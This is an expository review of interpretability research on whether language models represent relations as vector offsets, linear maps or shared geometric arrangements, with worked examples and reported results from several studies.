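Much research on this question starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of their internal vectors. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) found 612 papers using the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. The strong form of the hypothesis covers all features, and the weak form covers only some.

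Counterexamples have ruled out the strong form. Language models represent months and days of the week as circles, as word embeddings do with months, and some represent numbers as a spiral. The weak form is hard to refute, because a counterexample for one feature doesn't rule out linear representations of others. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representations is well defined only if it specifies the model, the layer, the feature and the test data. In Llama-2-7B, for example, researchers found directions at the final layer for gender, plurals and capitals, but not for parts and wholes.

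How well a linear classifier can read a feature from a model's internal vectors can depend on how the feature is defined. Researchers trained a small GPT model on records of the board game Othello, then used a linear classifier to try to read the board from the model's internal vectors. The classifier was 62% to 75% accurate at telling black pieces from white ones, but 99% accurate at telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's.

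The survey uses "feature" for properties of one word and for relations between two, but a direction for a property doesn't guarantee similar offsets. Suppose the first number in a vector measures how female a word is, and two pairs of male and female words have the offsets (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 5). Both offsets have the same component along the gender direction, so a classifier can read gender from it. The cosine between the offsets is only 0.04, because the words in each pair also differ in another way, which is not the same for both pairs.

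### A matrix and an offset for each relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a simple formula could replace the layers that turn a subject into an answer. For "Miles Davis plays the", the subject is *Miles Davis* and the answer is *trumpet*. Let $F(s)$ be the model's own calculation from the subject's vector at a middle layer to the vector that predicts the answer. Near an example subject $s_0$,

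$$F(s) \approx F(s_0) + W(s - s_0) = Ws + b, \qquad b = F(s_0) - W s_0.$$

The matrix $W$ is the Jacobian of $F$, which shows how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. They averaged $W$ and $b$ over eight examples of a relation, then multiplied $W$ by a constant because the changes it predicted were too small. As in the regression model of Bouraoui and colleagues, a constant offset is the special case in which multiplying by the matrix leaves every vector unchanged.

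They tested 47 relations on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, using only facts the model predicted correctly. They measured faithfulness, the share of subjects for which the formula predicts the same next token as the full model. For 48% of the relations, the formula matched the model on most subjects. For the relation between companies and their chief executives, it matched on less than 6% of companies, although GPT-J correctly predicted the chief executives of 69 companies.

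An offset without a matrix worked less well for every type of relation. This doesn't rule out constant offsets between words at the same layer, because $s$ came from a middle layer and the answer vector from the last one. The layers between them may change how the model encodes everything, and a single added vector can't correct for that.

For word forms, the matrix $W$ alone may be enough. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) drops the offset $b$ and finds that $Ws$ does nearly as well as the full formula on GPT-J and Llama-7b. Without $b$, a matrix that left vectors unchanged would return the original word, so $W$ must be producing the change in form. This is surprising because inflections have the most regular offsets in word embeddings.

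Hernandez and colleagues also used the formula to change the model's answers. To make GPT-J predict that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they subtracted Davis's answer vector from a guitarist's, multiplied the result by an approximate inverse of $W$, and added it to Davis's vector. Such edits tended to work for the relations where the formula was faithful, with a correlation of 0.84 between faithfulness and edit success. This is evidence that the model uses the information the formula extracts.

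Results also depend on the model and on the wording of the question. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained a linear map to predict how a model would answer a question about a sentence, using only the model's vector for the sentence. For questions about tense, the predicted probabilities were close to the model's own in Llama-3.1-8B, with a divergence of about 0.02, where 0 is a perfect match. In Gemma-2-2B the divergence was about 0.23. Rephrasing a question affected the results for some relations more than others.

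### Do the maps encode relations or properties?

A linear map that gives the right answers for a relation may still not be specific to that relation. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. If the maps encoded distinct relations, each would work only on its own relation's subjects.

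Many of the maps also worked on relations other than their own. The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a character trait and a university degree were interchangeable, scoring around 0.65 in any combination. The occupation map beat the character-trait map on character traits. These scores are weak evidence by themselves, since a question about gender has few possible answers. But the same pattern appeared for relations whose answers are countries and for different kinds of opposites, and in all three models tested.

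Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as the country associated with the subject, rather than specific relations. Such a map can link a landmark to its country and a person's name to a likely country of birth. If it returns *France*, we know that France is associated with the subject, but not whether the subject was born there or is located there.

Some overlaps had nothing to do with meaning. The map for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, probably because an adjective and its superlative, such as *big* and *biggest*, often start with the same token. Scoring only the first token can inflate results in other ways. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) reports that when OLMo-3-7B was asked where 91 people had studied, its answer began with "University" for 54 of them.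 A map that always returned that token would score well without distinguishing one university from another.

The overlap between maps also makes them easy to compress. The 47 separate matrices for GPT-J contain about 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues trained a shared structure with fewer than a million numbers that reproduced the correct answers better than the separate matrices did. The shared structure had an advantage in this comparison because they trained it on the facts themselves, while each separate matrix came from eight examples.

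They then tested whether the shared structure could produce maps for relations missing from its training data. Outside arithmetic, it succeeded only when the training data included a very similar relation. After training on arithmetic relations such as "plus 6" and "times 9", it produced maps for new ones with an average accuracy of 0.96. Numbers and operations fill their space much more densely and regularly than everyday relations do.

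### Where the relation enters the calculation

Rohweder and colleagues suggest why the maps work for some relations and not others. In OLMo-3-7B, the formula gave the same capital as the model for 87.5% of countries, but the same father for only 7.5% of people. They suspect a country's vector already makes its capital prominent before the model processes the question.

To test this, they built a map from the prompt "[name] is known for", which doesn't mention the relation. They then checked how highly this map ranked the model's answer to each relation's question. Across 28 relations, the ranking correlated at 0.74 with the faithfulness of the relation's own map. In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) similarly proposes that a subject's vector contains the answers to many relations as separate components, and that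 a linear map can extract each one.

If the subject's vector contains many answers, something has to select one. To find out what does, Rohweder and colleagues tested two relations, a country's capital and its largest city, on 22 countries where the two cities differ, such as Australia. They split each relation's formula into a part that depends on the subject, $Ws$, and a constant, $b$, then combined the subject part from one relation with the constant from the other. They did the same with the sports and playing positions of 24 athletes. The table shows the number of correct answers.

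| Constant taken from | Subjects | Own subject part | Other relation's subject part | Constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Playing position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

With the constant for capitals, the formula named 12 capitals whichever matrix it used. The constant therefore carries most of the information about which relation is meant, and the subject part identifies the country. These counts are small. The formula also captures only part of what the model does, since the full model answered correctly for all 22 countries.

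This partly supports the idea that models represent relations by adding vectors. But the constant is an average over many subjects, each in a prompt that states the relation, not the difference between the vectors for *Australia* and *Canberra*. Function vectors are similar. *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors* obtains one by adding up the outputs of about ten attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, as the model reads examples of a relation. A researcher can then add the vector for opposites while the model reads *rich* and check whether the model predicts *poor*.

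Rohweder and colleagues also show that subtraction can remove the answer. For 61 native speakers of French, they applied a map like the one above to the difference between each person's vector and those of eight other people. The token "French" had a median rank of 47 in the vocabulary when the eight weren't French speakers, but 665 when they were. Without the subtraction, it ranked 55th even with the French speakers. For people who spoke other languages, subtracting French speakers gave the best results. No comparison group is neutral for every relation, because subtraction removes whatever the two sides share.

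### Separating meaning from spelling

Because a language model's vectors mix meaning with spelling and grammar, Feucht and colleagues separated them before doing vector arithmetic. They used two kinds of attention head in Llama-2-7b, token heads, which copy the exact tokens of earlier words, and concept heads, which copy the words' meaning. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) provides evidence that concept heads copy meaning. Transferring their outputs from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt to a Japanese-to-Chinese one changed which concept the model expressed, but not the language it used.

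Each head has a matrix that determines what it copies from a vector. Feucht and colleagues added up the matrices of the top 80 concept heads to get a single matrix $L$, which they call a concept lens. They then tested whether

$$L\,v_{\text{Athens}} - L\,v_{\text{Greece}} + L\,v_{\text{China}} \approx L\,v_{\text{Beijing}}.$$

This step raised their accuracy from 47% to 80%. For capitals, it worked as well as giving the model five examples and asking it to continue. The corresponding token lens did best on spelling changes, such as *code* to *coding*, where Feucht and colleagues report about 80% accuracy, compared with about 30% for the original vectors. Plural nouns worked with either lens, but verb forms such as *searches* worked only with the token lens.

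So a pair of words can have one vector difference for meaning and another for spelling, even in the same layer. A researcher has to choose both the lens and the text placed before each word. Feucht and colleagues put "She travelled to" before every country and city, and "You will have to pay in" before currencies. Without the second phrase, accuracy on currencies was much lower, perhaps because the model doesn't represent *real* as Brazilian money when the word appears alone.

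The algebraic limits on constant offsets still apply after the transformation. Opposites, which are symmetric, failed with both lenses. Relations in which many words share an answer, such as mapping a word to its first letter, often failed too.

It isn't clear whether the model does this arithmetic itself. In a 2023 study of GPT-2 Medium by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, the later layers produced a vector that led from *Poland* to *Warsaw* when added. Feucht and colleagues suggest that this may be the same vector as the difference between *Athens* and *Greece* seen through the concept lens, but they haven't tested it.

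### Fillers and roles

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, explain why such arithmetic might work. They propose that a model represents a sentence as a set of roles, such as subject and object, each with a filler. In "the actor will see the chef", *actor* fills the subject role. The model combines each filler vector $f$ with its role vector $r$ by multiplying every number in one by every number in the other, written $f \otimes r$, and adds the results:

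$$h = f_{\text{actor}} \otimes r_{\text{subject}} + f_{\text{see}} \otimes r_{\text{verb}} + f_{\text{chef}} \otimes r_{\text{object}}.$$

If we replace *actor* with *linguist*, the verb and object terms cancel when we subtract, which leaves

$$(f_{\text{linguist}} - f_{\text{actor}}) \otimes r_{\text{subject}}.$$

The difference is the same whatever the verb and object are, so any two sentence pairs with this substitution form a parallelogram.

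The difference between two words' vectors can also depend on the role the words fill. Suppose *actor* is (1, 0), *linguist* is (0, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Replacing *actor* with *linguist* gives the difference (−1, 0, 1, 0) when the word is the subject and (0, −1, 0, 1) when it is the object. These two differences are perpendicular, although the words are the same.

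Zhang and McCoy trained a simple formula of this type, followed by a linear transformation, to reproduce the sentence vectors of six models. It accounted for more than 90% of the variation in three embedding models and more than 60% in three language models. In ModernBERT, one of the embedding models, differences between sentences with the same change of subject had an average cosine of 0.89 with one another. The differences the formula predicted had a cosine of 0.94 with the actual ones.

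These cosines are much higher than those for word relations, but the task is much easier because both sentence pairs swap the same two words. An analogy like *France* and *Paris* to *China* and *Beijing* links four different words. To cover such analogies, the account would need roles within a word's meaning, such as rank and sex for *queen*. That would make it similar to the attribute model of Korchinski and colleagues, and someone would still have to find the roles. Zhang and McCoy chose theirs in advance, using sentences that all had the same structure.

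A difference between roles can also be consistent without identifying a relation. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) studies facts stated in a prompt, using six relations, including *eats*. It finds a vector that switches the model's answer from a fact mentioned at one position to a fact mentioned at another. In a Qwen model, the vector from the same relation selected the intended fact in 72% of cases, and vectors from other relations did so in 70%, so the vector represents the order of the facts, whatever relation they describe.

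### How analogy emerges in a small transformer

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, tracked how a vector for a relation developed during training. They invented two groups of ten entities each. Every entity in the first group had a counterpart in the second, and the links within the two groups followed the same pattern. They trained a one-layer transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on the links within each group and on most of the pairs of counterparts. A special token $f$ meant "the counterpart of". They tested whether the model could complete the pairs they had held back.

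The model first memorised its training facts, then learned to combine two facts into a new one, and learned to find counterparts last. By then, it was doing something close to addition:

$$e_{\text{counterpart}} \approx e_{\text{entity}} + f.$$

Attention moved information about the entity to the token $f$, and the model added this information to the vector for $f$. As accuracy rose, the difference between the vectors for an entity and its counterpart became more closely aligned with the vector for $f$.

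Models learned this ability only in some settings. They never learned it when there were only 100 kinds of link, probably because the links then did too little to distinguish one entity from another. Models with 64 dimensions almost never learned it, and those with 512 learned it less easily than those with 128 or 256. Combining facts, by contrast, became steadily easier as the models grew.

Minegishi and colleagues looked for the same process in two Gemma 2 models, using a prompt that set out two small groups of meaningless symbols. They measured the total squared distance between counterparts, which they call Dirichlet energy:

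$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\|h_i - h_j\|^2,$$

where $A_{ij}$ is 1 for counterparts and 0 for other pairs. In the later layers, this distance fell as the probability of the correct answer rose. But a short distance doesn't imply a shared direction. Two pairs with the offsets (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) have low energy, and their offsets are perpendicular. The evidence for addition therefore comes mainly from the small model, which had a token for the relation in every question.

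### Water and temperature

In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested whether two sets of concepts can be arranged alike without sharing directions. They used 18 water words and phrases, such as *ice*, *steam* and *boiling water*, and temperatures in degrees Celsius and Fahrenheit. Their main model was gemma-2-2b-it.

For each concept, they averaged the model's internal vectors over texts that expressed the concept, subtracted the average for texts that didn't, and scaled the result to length 1. The texts about water didn't mention numerical temperatures, and the texts about temperatures didn't mention the water words. They then took the differences between concepts of the same kind, always from colder to warmer. For example, the difference from *icy water* to *boiling water* corresponded to the one from 1 °C to 100 °C. This gave 49 differences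 for water and 49 matching ones for temperature.

An invented example shows what they were looking for:

| Change | Water words | Temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| cold to warm, 8 °C to 35 °C | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| warm to hot, 35 °C to 55 °C | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| hot to boiling, 55 °C to 100 °C | (0, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 2) |

In both columns, the first two differences have a cosine of 0.71, as do the last two, and the first and third are perpendicular. The two sets therefore have the same arrangement, but each difference for water is perpendicular to its counterpart for temperature because the sets use different dimensions.

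Cowley and colleagues calculated the cosine distance between every two differences within each set, which gives 1,176 values for water and 1,176 for temperature. They then used a rank correlation to check whether the pairs of differences that were most alike for water were also most alike for temperature. For comparison, they shuffled the labels 5,000 times so that, for example, *snow* took the place of *boiling water*. These are the results for layer 10:

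| Measure | Celsius | Fahrenheit |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between the arrangements | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Average correlation after shuffling | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Mean cosine between matching differences | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Mean cosine between temperature differences | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The correlation after shuffling was above zero because two differences that start or end at the same concept are similar regardless of their labels. The real correlation of 0.62 was well above the range that shuffling usually produced. But matching differences were nearly perpendicular, since a cosine of 0.07 corresponds to an angle of about 86 degrees. Even among the water words, the mean cosine between differences was only 0.16, so there was no dominant direction for "warmer".

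Features learned by a sparse autoencoder gave the same impression. *Boiling water* and 100 °C had none of their 20 strongest features in common.

Cowley and colleagues repeated the test with three metaphors, which treat argument as war, ideas as food and importance as size. For instance, they matched *attack* with *criticise* and *digest* with *comprehend*. They used texts that contained only the literal senses. The arrangements again agreed better than after shuffling, while matching differences had mean cosines of 0.07 to 0.25. The result for food was less secure, because at layer 10 it was no longer significant once they removed one pair whose vectors didn't steer the model reliably.

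Professions gave a weaker result. Doctor, patient and clinic should correspond to lawyer, client and law firm, but only two of the ten pairs of professions agreed significantly better than chance. Cowley and colleagues suggest that the professions are too close together for this method, so other similarities hide the pattern. Each profession also had only six concepts, which makes a real pattern hard to detect.

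The main results held in two larger models, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen3-32B, but the temperature vectors represented particular temperatures poorly. When Cowley and colleagues added them to Gemma's activations to evoke a given Celsius temperature, the average score was between 0.19 and 0.50 out of 2, depending on the layer. Shuffling also can't rule out the simpler explanation that any two scales running smoothly from low to high might be arranged somewhat alike. The argument metaphor is better evidence on this point, because *attack*, *ally* and *weapon* don't form a scale.

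### What a shared arrangement means for a single difference

An arrangement is a set of comparisons between differences, so a single difference doesn't have one. Suppose we have only the vector from *icy water* to *boiling water* and want to know whether it means "warmer". Comparing it with a temperature difference won't help, because the two are almost perpendicular. Knowing the arrangement of all the water differences wouldn't help either, because rotating the water vectors together would change the direction of each difference but leave the cosines among them the same.

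The same result explains why an analogy could fail even if the model represents both sides well. When two offsets are equally long, the expected answer ranks above the third word only if their cosine exceeds 0.5. With a cosine of 0.07, adding the water difference to 1 °C would do very little to help us find 100 °C. To get from one set to the other, we would need a map estimated from several matched pairs.

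A low cosine doesn't prove that the two sets share no direction at all, though. If matching differences consist of a shared part and unrelated remainders, a cosine of 0.07 means that the shared part is about 26% as long as the whole difference. Averaging would make it easier to see. If water and temperature differences that don't match are about as similar as those that do, the cosine between the two averages would be roughly

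$$\frac{0.07}{\sqrt{0.16 \times 0.24}} \approx 0.36.$$

There may thus be a weak common direction for "warmer" that is visible across many pairs and almost invisible in one.

### Weighing directions against arrangement

The evidence for shared directions is strongest when the pairs have a lot in common. When pairs of sentences swapped the same two words, their difference vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.89. Country and capital pairs share their word classes, and Feucht and colleagues got good results for them by removing irrelevant information and searching among a short list of words. The evidence for shared arrangement comes from concepts as far apart as water and numbers. The two findings are compatible because a model could use a shared direction for similar pairs and only a shared arrangement for dissimilar ones.

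Liu and colleagues looked for parallelograms inside four of the language models whose analogies people had rated. They measured how parallel the offsets were in every fourth layer and used this to predict the ratings. The standardised coefficients were between 0.03 and 0.09, compared with 0.19 for GloVe, and were even lower when the words were presented as part of the analogy. The models produced good analogies without clear parallelograms in their vectors. However, Liu and colleagues used the original vectors, without anything like a concept lens, so information about spelling and grammar may have hidden some of the regularity.

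Experiments that change a model's vectors favour addition. Hernandez and colleagues changed the model's answers by adding a vector to the subject's vector, and function vectors also work by addition. Cowley and colleagues haven't shown that a model uses the shared arrangement they found. But the added vectors that work come from prompts that state the relation or from many examples of it, and researchers already know which relation each vector represents when they add it.
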